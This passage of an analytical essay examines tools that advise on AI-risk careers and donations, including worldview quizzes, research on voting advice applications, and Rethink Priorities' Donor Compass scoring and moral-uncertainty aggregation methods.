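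It also leaves out personal fit. If one intervention has a multiplier of 5 and another has 4, someone who would be more than 25% more productive in the second should choose it. Differences in productivity between people are often much larger than that, especially where the work depends on years of training. A specialist in chip supply chains would need to be only about 11% better at compute governance than at lab standards to overturn the 5 to 4.5 ranking above. Personal fit matters less to someone choosing a first job, and to a donor, because the value of a donation doesn't depend on the donor's skills.

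The value of working on an intervention also depends on how many people already work on it. Suppose returns diminish so that one more worker adds the intervention's multiplier divided by the number of people already there. If 200 people work on an intervention with a multiplier of 5 and 50 people work on one with a multiplier of 4, a newcomer adds 5 ÷ 200 = 0.025 in the first and 4 ÷ 50 = 0.08 in the second, so the lower-rated intervention is more than three times as good a choice. The wiki's multipliers could already account for crowding, but readers can't tell without a derivation. If they do, they would need revising whenever people moved between interventions. If many users followed the same table, they would crowd its top-rated intervention.

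The third omission is uncertainty about the multipliers. Suppose each true score has about a two-in-three chance of lying between half and double the calculated one, and that the errors are independent. That would be quite accurate for guesses about the value of AI policy. Lab standards would then have about a 54% chance of truly scoring higher than compute governance, and about a 59% chance of truly scoring higher than pausing. A ranking little better than a coin toss is a poor basis for telling people that their careers are incoherent. It would be fairer to ask them why they chose their work, and to treat the table as one possible reason to reconsider.

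### Tools that classify without advising

Some builders make tools that sort people or arguments but leave users to decide what to do, so the builders don't need multipliers or make claims about what works.

*A tool for visualizing the worldviews of AI Governance writers* presents a website that sorts writers using categories from *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The website shows where each writer stands on the main disputed questions and which overall strategy they favour most. The developer built it because small differences in assumptions can grow into large differences in conclusions, which makes it hard for readers to see what two people are arguing about. The developer admits that the scores contain inaccuracies and recommends reading the writers themselves afterwards. Readers who disagree with a score can check it against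 the writer's own work, which they can't do with a multiplier for compute governance.

Another tool is an interactive guide to arguments about AI risk, which Vael Gates and Lukas Trötzmüller based on interviews. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about their hopes and fears for the technology, and Trötzmüller interviewed 22 people from effective altruism who doubted AI risk or the value of working on it. Each main chapter opens with an argument, and readers say whether they agree. Those who disagree pick the objection closest to their own, can read a reply to it, and then say whether they find the reply plausible. The last page shows a summary of their answers next to those of the average visitor.

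The guide gives no recommendation, but its design isn't neutral. Its replies go to readers who reject an argument for taking AI risk seriously, so sceptics meet the most resistance. Gates and Trötzmüller themselves worried that readers who have only a few objections to choose from, and then get a lot of text arguing against their choice, might hold their view more firmly, and that this harm could outweigh the benefit. Still, readers learn which step of the argument they reject. That is more useful for a decision than a label because it identifies the belief that new evidence would have to change.

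The AI Compass, the best-known quiz of 2026, gives its users only a label. Made by a developer known as bambamramfan, it places people on a chart that runs from "overhyped" to "transformative" horizontally and from "bad" to "good" vertically. In *The AI Compass*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a version with 29 questions and 30 archetypes, each with a well-known person as its "patron saint". He got the Garage Tinkerer, whose patron saint is Willison himself. The reviewer at FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, got the Org Chart Survivor and suspected that AI had produced both the questions and the classifications.

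A later version had only 15 questions. The blogger behind *graham-pilled toward ai* took it and was matched to the Venture Capitalist archetype, with scores of +4.3 for impact and +4.9 for "valence", meaning how good or bad AI is. Those scores put the blogger slightly beyond the investor Paul Graham, the archetype's patron saint. It is unclear how the archetypes were placed on the chart, or whether any patron saint other than Willison took the quiz, so the method doesn't justify reporting scores to a decimal place.

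The quiz works well as entertainment, but it would fail as an input to a decision because its vertical axis mixes forecasts with values. A person can land near "bad" by expecting human extinction, by expecting mass unemployment, or by disliking machine-made art, and these people would have little reason to support the same policies. The fixed answer options also leave out some views, such as the view that AI systems might be conscious but that this shouldn't change how people treat them. Donor Compass also relies on fixed answer options, and its options affect where money goes.

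*AI Safety Compass*, a separate quiz with 40 questions, has an "alignment" axis and an "access" axis. The access axis covers a single policy question, how open models should be. The alignment axis runs from a belief, scepticism about AI risk, to a priority, safety research. This builds in the assumption that people who take the risk seriously will want more research, so a classification can contain advice even when its builder doesn't intend any. Someone who thinks the risk is enormous and that research can't reduce it has no natural place on the axis.

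### What happens when millions of people use such a tool

Nobody has studied these AI tools closely, but political scientists have spent years studying a similar tool, the voting advice application. These applications ask voters whether they agree with a few dozen policy statements, compare the answers with the parties' positions and show which party is closest. The first one, the Dutch StemWijzer, appeared on paper in 1989. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues report in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* that more than half of voters used one before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden.

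Building a quiz begins with choosing the statements. In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) tested how much that choice matters. They used 50 statements that political scientists at four Belgian universities had shortlisted for a real voting aid, which ended up including 36. A random sample of 1,000 Belgians had answered all 50. There are about 937 billion ways to choose 36 statements from 50, so the researchers drew 500,000 of these combinations at random and worked out which party each respondent would have been told to vote for under each one.

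| Party or alliance (Flanders) | Average share of the advice | Lowest and highest share | Share of the vote in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian democrats (CD&V-N-VA) | 16.0% | 5% to 32% | 29.6% |
| Liberals (VLD-Vivant) | 6.8% | 0.3% to 23% | 18.8% |
| Far right (Vlaams Belang) | 12.5% | 4% to 26% | 19.0% |

Different quizzes could thus make the Christian democrats look like a minor party or the country's largest, even when the same people answered with the same opinions. Such extremes are rare, though. The party's standard deviation was 4.1 points, so about two-thirds of the quizzes would have given it between 12% and 20% of the advice.

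The experiment probably understates the problem in two respects. Any two selections of 36 statements from a list of 50 share at least 22, so the half a million quizzes were fairly similar. A party's share of the advice can also stay the same while many individuals get different advice, if the gains and losses cancel out. Comparing two real applications avoids both limitations. Walgrave and colleagues cite a study of the 2006 Dutch election in which only 43% of the people who used both StemWijzer and its rival Kieskompas got the same advice from each. StemWijzer recommended the Socialist Party to 28% of them, while Kieskompas recommended it to 12%.

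The shortlist also had a slant that no selection of statements could remove. On average, the socialist alliance received 39.2% of the advice, compared with 16.3% of the vote. Some gap is expected because people don't vote on policy alone, but the shortlist heavily favoured one side even though the builders had balanced it by topic and direction and the parties had accepted it. Builders don't usually check how the advice is distributed when they choose statements. The builder of an AI tool could easily do so by running a varied sample of invented users through it and counting how often each intervention ranks first.

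When Walgrave and colleagues weighted each statement by how much attention the party's manifesto gave to its topic, the average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points. They conclude that weighting makes the choice of statements matter even more. But about three-quarters of the rise came from the liberals, and the spread narrowed for the greens, so the conclusion may not hold for other countries or parties.

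The wording of a statement can change people's answers. In Dutch experiments, people were more likely to reject a ban on wearing niqabs in public than to agree that niqabs should be allowed, although both answers express the same opinion. This kind of effect appeared in about one in three questions. Moving a statement to a different topic heading changed the answers to about one in eight questions.

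### The same answers, a different formula

Even with the statements fixed, the builder has to choose how to measure closeness. Suppose a quiz has four statements and scores agreement as +1, neutrality as 0 and disagreement as −1. A voter agrees with all four. Party A agrees with three and disagrees with the fourth, while Party B agrees with two and is neutral on the other two.

| Method | Party A | Party B | Closer party |
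|---|---|---|---|
| Count identical answers | 3 | 2 | A |
| Add up the differences | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Add up the squared differences | 4 | 2 | B |

A quiz can count identical answers, which gives a neutral answer no more credit than an opposing one. It can instead square the differences between answers, so that one outright conflict lowers the match score more than two mild ones do. Both methods are defensible, and a voter would have to think about which they prefer.

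Compass-style tools average answers into one or two dimensions before comparing them, so opposite answers can cancel out. A voter who agrees with one statement and disagrees with another on the same axis averages 0, and so does a party that takes the reverse position on both. The chart would show them at the same point on that axis even though they disagree on both statements. The AI Compass could make the same error if it averages answers this way.

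Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, applied alternative methods like these to real users' answers to StemWijzer. Most users would have received different advice under another spatial model (a way of representing voters and parties as points in a space). This result is stronger than the Belgian simulation's in one way, because it concerns advice to individuals and holds the questions constant. Users can see the questions and object to them, but have no similar way to notice the formula. Otjes and Louwerse (2014), in *Spatial models in voting advice applications*, found that the makers of compass-style applications had justified their choice of dimensions only in very general terms.

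Tools for AI risk face these problems, and their builders also have to predict what interventions would achieve. Matching "short timelines" with "compute governance", for example, requires a prediction of what compute governance would achieve if timelines were short. A voting application only compares the user's opinions with those of the parties, which can confirm their own positions, so well-chosen statements and a sensible formula are enough to show roughly which party agrees with the user most. An AI table designed with the same care can still be wrong if compute governance doesn't work.

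### Whether people follow the advice

Flaws in a tool's advice matter more if users follow it. A 2021 meta-analysis of 22 studies, covering more than 73,000 participants and 25 elections in nine countries, found that users of voting advice applications had 1.87 times the odds of reporting that they voted (95% confidence interval 1.50 to 2.33). An odds ratio of that size would raise a turnout of 70% to about 81%. The odds ratio for an effect on which party people chose was 1.44 (1.16 to 1.78). Use was only weakly linked to knowledge of the issues (partial correlation 0.09).

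An effect that large on turnout probably isn't real. Many of the studies simply compared people who used voting advice applications with people who didn't, and users are already more interested in politics. Most randomised experiments found little or no effect. In Switzerland, the application smartvote reached different cantons at different times, so researchers could compare places that already had it with places that didn't. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) reports no effect on turnout, but voters did split their ballots between parties more often, and no particular party seemed to gain.

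Germann and colleagues argue that the earlier experiments were poorly suited to detecting an effect on party choice. Most invited a random group of people to use an application and compared that group with everyone else. In one German experiment, 65% of the invited group used an application, but so did 29% of the others. Usage differed by only 36 percentage points, so even if using the application had changed 10% of votes, the gap between the groups would have been about 3.6 points. In a Swiss experiment, usage was 83% and 69%, so the same effect would have produced a gap of only 1.4 points.

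The experiments also measured the wrong outcome. Researchers counted how many people switched party, but did not know what advice each person had received. Advice can confirm a choice as well as change it. If half of users become five percentage points more likely to switch and the other half five points less likely, the average effect on switching is zero, even though the application influenced everyone.

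Germann and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid both problems. They surveyed more than 3,000 British voters around the 2024 general election and sent a random group to an application, which those voters had to complete to finish the survey and be paid. The control group answered the same policy questions without seeing any advice, so the researchers knew what advice each person would have got. Voters who saw their results moved towards the recommended parties straight afterwards. The shift had shrunk by election day but was still substantial. The advice also affected how undecided voters voted, but it didn't change turnout. When the researchers analysed the same data in the old way, by counting switchers, the effect on preferences disappeared.

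A second experiment, among people who had found the application on their own, suggested that the immediate effects were not just a result of paying participants. Together with the findings on statements and formulas, this is uncomfortable for builders, because choices they make without much thought change the advice, and the advice changes some people's votes.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to use an AI-risk tool and then recorded where they gave money or what they worked on. The closest evidence is the record of answers from visitors to Gates and Trötzmüller's guide, but without a control group, it's impossible to separate people the guide persuaded from people who already agreed. The voting studies can't be used to estimate how much an AI-risk tool would change people's choices. People may follow career advice less readily than voting advice because changing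 careers can take years. But the voters who were swayed in Britain were the undecided ones, and someone who turns to a quiz to find out how to respond to AI risk is likely to be undecided too.

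## How does a donation tool turn a worldview into an allocation?

Donor Compass calculates its advice from the user's values and from estimates of what each charitable fund achieves, whereas the quizzes described so far return a label or a stored answer. Rethink Priorities launched it in May 2026 together with the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses the same model to divide pooled donations among eight funds working on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The quiz has four main questions with preset answers, and an advanced mode shows all the inputs. Rethink Priorities advises most donors to take its default allocation and offers the quiz to those who want to see which allocation follows from their own values.

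The tool had two predecessors. The 2023 cross-cause model, which Derek Shiller introduced for Rethink Priorities, based each result on 150,000 simulations in which projects could succeed, fail or backfire. Once the model included the distant future, the average result for work on existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) switched between positive and negative from run to run and stabilised only after billions of simulations. The 2024 Portfolio Builder let users set a budget, choose how quickly returns diminish and pick an attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities found that maximising expected value usually sent most or all of the money to existential risk, while even slight risk aversion moved much of it to global health and animal welfare.

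### Scoring one fund

The worked examples in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* begin with a user who has a single worldview and $10 million to give. This user cares only about humans, gives some weight to the distant future and is neutral about risk, so only expected value counts. A year of human life has a moral weight of 1, a year of disability avoided 0.8, a doubling of one person's income for a year 0.3, and any effect on animals 0. Discount factors set how much effects count in each of six periods.

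For each kind of effect that a fund has, the score is:

score = w × Σ v(t) × d(t)

Here w is the moral weight of the effect, v(t) is the amount of it in period t, and d(t) is the discount factor for that period. A fund's total is the sum over all its effects. The table shows the calculation for the "lives saved" line of GiveWell's fund, which supports global health programmes.

| Period | Value | Discount factor | Contribution |
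|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | 11,706 | 1.00 | 11,706 |
| 5–10 years | 910 | 0.95 | 864.5 |
| 10–20 years | 325 | 0.85 | 276.3 |
| 20–100 years | 65 | 0.70 | 45.5 |
| 100–500 years | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 500+ years | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The contributions add up to about 12,892, while the walkthrough prints 12,895, a difference too small to matter. Less disability and higher incomes bring GiveWell's total to 20,024. Despite the label, the values must be years of life, because Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* gives impact per $1 million, and 11,706 lives for $1 million would mean saving a life for about $85.

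Ninety per cent of these life-years fall in the first five years, so GiveWell's score hardly depends on how much the user cares about the future. That concern almost entirely determines the score of Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity fund. Its estimated effect after 500 years is around 10³² years of human life, because preventing extinction makes every later generation possible. Even with a discount factor of 0.10, its score is about 10³¹, and the tool gives it the user's whole $10 million.

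Ten billion people living on Earth for a billion years would live a total of 10¹⁹ years. An estimate that $1 million yields ten trillion times as many years of life only makes sense if humanity spreads far beyond Earth. The 2023 model assumed that it would, given enough time, and its results depended mainly on how fast people settled space and how long they lasted. Rethink Priorities explained to a commenter that in the current model, extinction risk is unusually high today and falls if humanity survives this period. A temporary reduction in risk can then secure a very long future.

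These numbers are so large that, in practice, the last discount factor changes the advice only when it is set to zero. For the effects after 500 years to count for no more than GiveWell's total, the factor would have to fall from 0.10 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. A user who chose 0.001 to express deep doubt about the distant future would get the same advice as one who chose 1. Someone who doubts all effects beyond a century also has to set the factor for years 100 to 500 to zero.

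### Where the estimates come from

Users choose the weights and discount factors, but Rethink Priorities supplies the values that those weights and factors multiply. For the animal funds, one input is the number of hens that The Humane League, an animal charity, helps per dollar through its campaigns against cages. A Rethink Priorities staff member described the calculation. An outside evaluator estimated 11 hens per dollar for 2025, with a range of 2 to 44. The charity's own report gave 2 hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024, excluding hens that left cages earlier because its campaigns had sped up the change.

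The staff member therefore multiplied the charity's figure of 2 hens per dollar by 6 to 15 to account for speeding things up, then cut the result by 70% because new money probably achieves less than past money did. The staff member called the 70% a rough guess. These adjustments gave a range of 3.6 to 9 hens. Weighting that range equally with the evaluator's estimate produced an overall figure of 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. Without the multiplier, the charity's figure would have fallen to 0.6 hens, so the adjustments matter more here than the report's evidence.

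That is a normal way to make an estimate when the data are poor, and publishing the steps let a reader discover that the range should have ended at 29 instead of 22. But a donor who answers four questions about values will see none of this. Hens per dollar is also one of the easier quantities to estimate, whereas nobody can count extinctions prevented.

### Dividing a larger budget

If each fund had a fixed score, the best one would receive every dollar of any budget. The model avoids this with a diminishing-returns multiplier for each fund, which starts at 1 and falls as the fund receives more money. At 0.5, an extra dollar does half as much good as the first dollar did. Rethink Priorities draws these curves from its own assessments, outside experts and the fund managers. It then hands out the budget in increments, each going to the fund with the highest value of:

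score × multiplier at the fund's current level of funding

With $100 million and increments of $10 million, the same user's money goes to two funds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | Bio | Nuclear | Bio | Nuclear | Bio | Nuclear | Bio | Bio | Nuclear | Bio |

Sentinel Bio receives 60% of the money and Longview Philanthropy's nuclear weapons fund receives 40%. Their starting scores are 1.12 × 10³¹ and 1.11 × 10³¹, so a 1% drop in Sentinel Bio's multiplier would put the nuclear fund ahead. Sentinel Bio wins round 8 even though it already has $40 million and the nuclear fund has only $30 million, so the nuclear fund's returns must have fallen further by then.

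The two funds have almost equal scores, so a small revision to either score could change which fund receives the first $10 million. The user isn't torn between the two causes, even though the split looks like a compromise. GiveWell would receive money only if the multipliers of all the catastrophic-risk funds fell almost to zero.

The curves also don't distinguish between the reasons returns diminish. An extra dollar might do less good because the remaining projects are less likely to succeed, or because they are more likely to backfire. A risk-neutral donor needs only the average result, but a cautious donor would want to know which it is.

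### Distrusting the best outcomes

For each fund, the simulations produce a range of possible impacts, and the risk profile reduces that range to one score. The neutral profile takes the average. The upside-sceptical profile is for users who suspect that the best results are too good to be true. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and gives full weight to everything up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, an outcome at percentile p has the weight:

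weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

The weight is 22% at the 98th percentile, 1% at the 99th, and zero from the 99.9th on. The model then divides by the average weight, which raises the influence of the remaining outcomes by about 2%.

When the user from the first example switches to this profile and changes nothing else, the whole $10 million moves from Sentinel Bio to GiveWell.

| Fund | Neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
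|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

GiveWell's score falls by 1% because its best outcomes aren't much better than its typical ones. The lead fund's score falls by 9%. The scores of the three catastrophic-risk funds turn negative, even though a user who discounts a benefit would expect a score near zero.

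Suppose that in 1,000 simulations a project has no effect 985 times, does 1,000 units of good 5 times and does 100 units of harm 10 times. Its expected value is (5 × 1,000 − 10 × 100) ÷ 1,000 = +4. All the good outcomes lie above the 99.5th percentile, so the upside-sceptical profile removes nearly all of their value. The harmful outcomes, at the bottom of the ranking, keep their full weight, so the project's value falls to about −1.

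| Risk profile | What it does | Score of the made-up project |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Takes the average | +4 |
| Downside-critical | Multiplies harms by 5 | 0 |
| Upside-sceptical | Discounts the best 2.5% of outcomes | −1 |
| Combined | Does both | −5 |

The made-up project's most likely outcome is no effect, but its score is negative because the profile discounts rare benefits but not rare harms. Rethink Priorities explains the negative scores by writing that the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful, but a score can be negative without that. The Portfolio Builder offered a rule that cut off both ends of the range. With 1% removed from each end, the project would score zero.

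Some users will want the one-sided rule. People who run a project have reasons to exaggerate its benefits and few reasons to exaggerate its harms, which is a reason to distrust the good tail more than the bad one. But a user who only distrusts calculations about the next million years gets something quite different, because the catastrophic-risk funds' scores still come from the distant future and are still enormous. Taken literally, these scores imply that paying Sentinel Bio to turn down $1 million would do far more good than anything GiveWell could fund. The tool doesn't offer that option, so the user sees only a sensible-looking recommendation to give to global health.

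GiveWell wins partly because the model leaves out any effects its grants might have after 100 years. Saving lives and raising incomes might slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction, and at this scale even a tiny change in that risk would far outweigh a score of 20,000. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* lists such indirect effects among the things the model doesn't yet include.

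The data also contain several versions of a more gradual rule called weighted linear utility, which has no cut-off percentile. It gives larger benefits less weight and larger harms more weight. The launch version offered eight risk profiles in total, and the choice of profile can affect the result more than any of the moral weights.

### Why the AI fund gets nothing

Longview's AI fund receives none of the $100 million, even though the user is risk-neutral and cares about the distant future. Its risk-neutral score is about a tenth of the other two catastrophic-risk funds' scores, so it would get its first increment only after both of those funds' multipliers had dropped below roughly 10%.

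The low score doesn't mean the model treats AI as a small risk. Comparing each fund's neutral and upside-sceptical scores shows roughly how much value the sceptical profile removes from the best outcomes and how much is left in the others.

| Fund (in units of 10³⁰) | Value removed from the best outcomes | Everything else | Neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | +11.7 | −0.5 | 11.2 |
| Nuclear fund | +11.6 | −0.5 | 11.1 |
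| AI fund | +27.6 | −26.5 | 1.1 |

The AI fund has the largest potential benefit if things go well, more than twice that of biosecurity. Across its other possible outcomes, it also has about fifty times as much expected harm as biosecurity, which nearly cancels the benefit. The 2023 model had already given AI projects a substantial chance of raising the risk they were supposed to lower. The Portfolio Builder's example was an AI research institute that accidentally drew attention to dangerous capabilities.

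The AI fund's neutral score is the small difference between two huge numbers, so small changes in the inputs can shift it substantially. It would fall to zero if the best outcomes were worth 4% less and would match Sentinel Bio's if they were worth 37% more. The current model runs between thousands and millions of simulations per fund, whereas its 2023 predecessor needed billions before averages of this kind stopped changing sign. If the current model has the same problem, chance may have helped determine whether the AI fund's score was positive or negative. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* page warns that the division among the catastrophic-risk funds deserves less confidence than the rest of the allocation.

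A user's P(doom) has little influence on the allocation. In the launch version, users who thought a near-term AI catastrophe X% likely could take X% off the score of every fund that doesn't work on AI, since the catastrophe might undo those funds' work. With the March figures, X would have to exceed 90% for the AI fund to overtake Sentinel Bio. The AI fund's own score doesn't change, because the model uses the same estimates of what each fund achieves for every worldview. A higher P(doom) should also make AI safety work more valuable, since there is more risk to remove, but the model doesn't account for this.

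Even if the score did respond, a higher P(doom) would not help the AI fund much. If the user believes AI is twice as dangerous as the model assumes, and safety projects still remove or add the same share of the risk, then benefits and harms both double. The AI fund's score rises from 1.1 to 2.2, which is still a fifth of Sentinel Bio's. If the user instead accepts the model's level of risk but thinks safety work does half as much harm, the score becomes 27.6 − 13.3 = 14.3, and the AI fund comes first. For this donor, the estimate of how often AI safety work backfires therefore matters much more than P(doom), but Rethink Priorities supplies that estimate.

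### The model since March 2026

All the scores above come from the March 31, 2026 dataset, and Rethink Priorities has since changed the data and the structure. By the May launch, it had replaced the walkthrough's $10 million increments with $2 million ones. By November, the version described in its *Methodology* had also split several inputs that used to combine different beliefs in one number.

| In the walkthrough or launch version | By November 2026 |
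|---|---|
| One discount factor per period | A wash-out factor and a cluelessness factor per period |
| One percentage off all funds outside AI risk | An AI multiplier for each fund |
| One menu of risk profiles | Separate sceptical profiles and risk profiles |
| One moral weight per animal | A probability of moral status, and a weight if the animal has it |

The wash-out factor covers the possibility that effects fade or that the future is smaller than the model assumes. The cluelessness factor covers the possibility that nobody can tell whether the effects are good or bad, in which case the user may prefer to set them aside. If the two multiply, as their definitions suggest, a wash-out factor of 0.5 and a cluelessness factor of 0.2 reproduce the old discount factor of 0.10, but the user can now see how much each doubt contributes. Someone who distrusts all calculations about the distant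 future can also set the cluelessness factor for that period to zero, which removes both harms and benefits, instead of using a risk profile that leaves the harms in. Whether a factor is zero still matters far more than its exact value, because any value above zero is multiplied by an astronomically large number.

Splitting the risk menu separates a donor's beliefs about the estimates from their attitude to risk. The sceptical profile adjusts for estimates that the donor thinks are inflated. The risk profile then applies the donor's attitude to the remaining risk, for example by penalising a fund that may achieve nothing. A donor can now distrust extreme estimates without being risk-averse, or the reverse.

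Replacing the single weight for animal suffering with a range of possible weights matters only to risk-averse donors. Suppose a grant spares chickens 100 years of suffering. If chickens certainly suffer half as much as humans would, the grant is worth 50 units. If there is a 50% chance that they suffer as much as humans and a 50% chance that they feel nothing, the grant is worth either 100 units or none, which also averages 50. A risk-neutral donor values the two cases equally, but a risk-averse donor prefers the certain 50. The old method used a weight of 0.5 in both cases, so it could not reflect that preference.

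The new AI multipliers represent how developments in AI would change what a fund achieves, excluding the chance that extinction cuts its work short. A multiplier above 1 might suit a fund whose research AI will speed up, while a multiplier below 1 might suit a fund whose plans AI will make obsolete. The model also now weights years of life saved separately from years lived by people born later. This should suit donors with a person-affecting view, who count only the interests of people who already exist. They could set the weight for people born later to zero, which would remove most of the value that makes the catastrophic-risk scores so large.

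The Cross-Cause Fund's allocation combines many worldviews and is very different from the single-worldview examples. Commenters on the launch announcement put animal welfare's share of the May 18 split at 46%, including 13% of the total for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. In November, Rethink Priorities still described animal welfare's share as relatively large, citing the number of animals involved, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks.

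Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution has since sent out more than $700,000. The recommended percentages assume a budget of $200 million, so this was about 0.35% of the intended total, and less than half of one increment. In the walkthrough, the first $10 million all went to one fund, and a second fund received money only later. Rethink Priorities justifies using the large-budget split from the start by treating each gift as part of a "megadonor" made up of everyone who contributes. That works if the money eventually arrives, but if the fund stays small, part of it will have gone to options that look best only after much larger sums have used up better ones. At the full $200 million, the recommended share for some funds is several times their current budget, and Rethink Priorities may hold part of the money back until they can use it.

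The model divides money between funds but not between years, so the user's timelines affect separate advice about whether to give now or later. Rethink Priorities thinks transformative AI may arrive within a decade and could bring both very high investment returns and new things to fund, so it suggests that risk-neutral donors consider saving a decent share of their money. It suggests giving more now to donors who are worried about AI safety and want to fund it before it is too late, and to those who think transformative AI is unlikely within ten years.

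## How can advice be combined when a person holds several worldviews?

Many people are torn between several worldviews. To advise them, a tool needs an aggregation method, a procedure for combining the worldviews' recommendations or scores into one decision. Rethink Priorities continues its walkthrough with a donor who has $10 million and puts 80% credence in the upside-sceptical worldview and 20% in the risk-neutral one, which the walkthrough calls longtermist. Both worldviews count only humans and use the same moral weights and discount factors. As before, the sceptical worldview favours GiveWell and the longtermist one favours Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity fund.

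Philosophers have proposed many aggregation methods, mostly for moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is true. For this donor, the methods' recommendations range from giving GiveWell the whole $10 million to giving it nothing.

### Following the most credible worldview

The simplest method, My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory with the highest credence. GiveWell then receives the whole $10 million. This method doesn't require comparing scores across theories.

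However, the answer depends on how finely a person divides the theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare, and 10% in egoism. If this person distinguishes ten equally plausible versions of utilitarianism, each has only 9%, and egoism becomes the favourite with 10%. The donor could run into the same problem, because Rethink Priorities describes the upside-sceptical profile's 97.5th-percentile threshold as a judgment call. If the donor spread the 80% evenly over five slightly different thresholds, each version would have 16%, and all the money would go to biosecurity.

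One repair is to choose the "favourite option", the one most likely to be permissible, instead of following the "favourite theory", the one with the most credence. Newberry and Ord compare the two methods using a woman ordering dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates' welfare matters too, 10% that all animals' welfare matters, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. She would enjoy the pork pie most, so her favourite theory recommends it. But the linguine with clams is permissible under two theories with a combined credence of 50%, so it is her favourite option.

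Neither method considers how much is at stake. If only humans matter, the meals differ only slightly in how much pleasure they give. Under the other theories, ordering the wrong meal could cause an animal to suffer and die, or break an absolute rule. Newberry and Ord think a method sensitive to stakes would probably recommend the lentil curry, even though it is the least likely of the three meals to be permissible.

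### Splitting the budget by credence

The donor could instead let each worldview control a share of the money equal to the donor's credence in it, which sends $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses this proposal for someone who would give 60% of their donations to global health. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, also gives each theory resources in proportion to credence, but then imagines the theories' representatives bargaining over how to use them. Splitting requires no comparison between theories, and a worldview with 20% credence can't control more than 20% of the budget.

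The walkthrough applies the same method to two portfolios of $100 million. In one, the donor has 70% credence in the longtermist worldview and 30% in the sceptical one. Sentinel Bio receives $40 million, and the nuclear fund and GiveWell receive $30 million each. The other portfolio adds a worldview that gives weight to animals.

| Worldview | Credence | Where its share goes |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist, humans only | 45% | Sentinel Bio $27 million, nuclear fund $18 million |
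| Upside-sceptical, animals count | 40% | Animal welfare funds $40 million |
| Upside-sceptical, humans only | 15% | GiveWell $15 million |

Each worldview's share of the money equals its credence. Cost-effectiveness estimates determine which funds a worldview supports, but not how much money it controls. If new evidence showed that GiveWell's grants did ten times as much good as expected, GiveWell would still receive $15 million, unless it also became the best option under another worldview. Splitting the money this way protects the budget from extreme estimates, but it also means that the size of an estimate has no effect on the shares even when the evidence for it is good.

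### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a method that takes into account how strongly each theory favours an option, which they call the option's "choiceworthiness". The method weights each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, as in the lookup-table example, and selects the option with the highest total. Under this method, someone who is 60% sure that eating meat is fine, but 40% sure that it is as bad as cannibalism, might reasonably order the vegetables.

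With the published scores, Sentinel Bio's total for the 80/20 donor is:

0.2 × (1.12 × 10³¹) + 0.8 × (−5.18 × 10²⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰

GiveWell's total is 0.2 × 20,024 + 0.8 × 19,796, or about 19,800. The whole $10 million therefore goes to biosecurity, although the donor has 80% credence in a worldview under which biosecurity grants do harm.

The walkthrough explains that the 80% makes no practical difference because the sceptical worldview's scores are only around 10⁴. That is true of GiveWell's score, but the table gives Sentinel Bio a sceptical score of about −5 × 10²⁹, which is large enough to matter. Sentinel Bio's total turns negative when the longtermist credence falls below:

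(5.18 × 10²⁹) ÷ (1.12 × 10³¹ + 5.18 × 10²⁹) ≈ 4.4%

A donor should give everything to Sentinel Bio at 5% credence in the longtermist worldview, but everything to GiveWell at 4%. The threshold is this high only because the sceptical profile keeps distant harms while discounting distant benefits. If the sceptical score were zero, a longtermist credence of about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ would be enough to direct all the money to biosecurity.

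Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A theory that hardly anyone believes can determine the decision if the stakes under that theory are enormous. Fanaticism can also work against catastrophic-risk funds. The AI fund scores so far below zero under the sceptical worldview that a credence of about 4% in that worldview is enough to make the fund's total score negative.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of a woman who is almost certain that insects feel nothing, but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think she is arguably making a mistake, but aren't sure. According to Newberry and Ord, the philosopher Nick Beckstead showed that rules that avoid such fanaticism either are too timid, refusing small risks for arbitrarily large gains, or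 can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Whether the scores can be added

As with the lookup table's multipliers, adding scores from different theories makes sense only if the scores share a unit. Otherwise, Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* warns, the recommendation may be a "mere artifact" of how someone wrote the numbers down.

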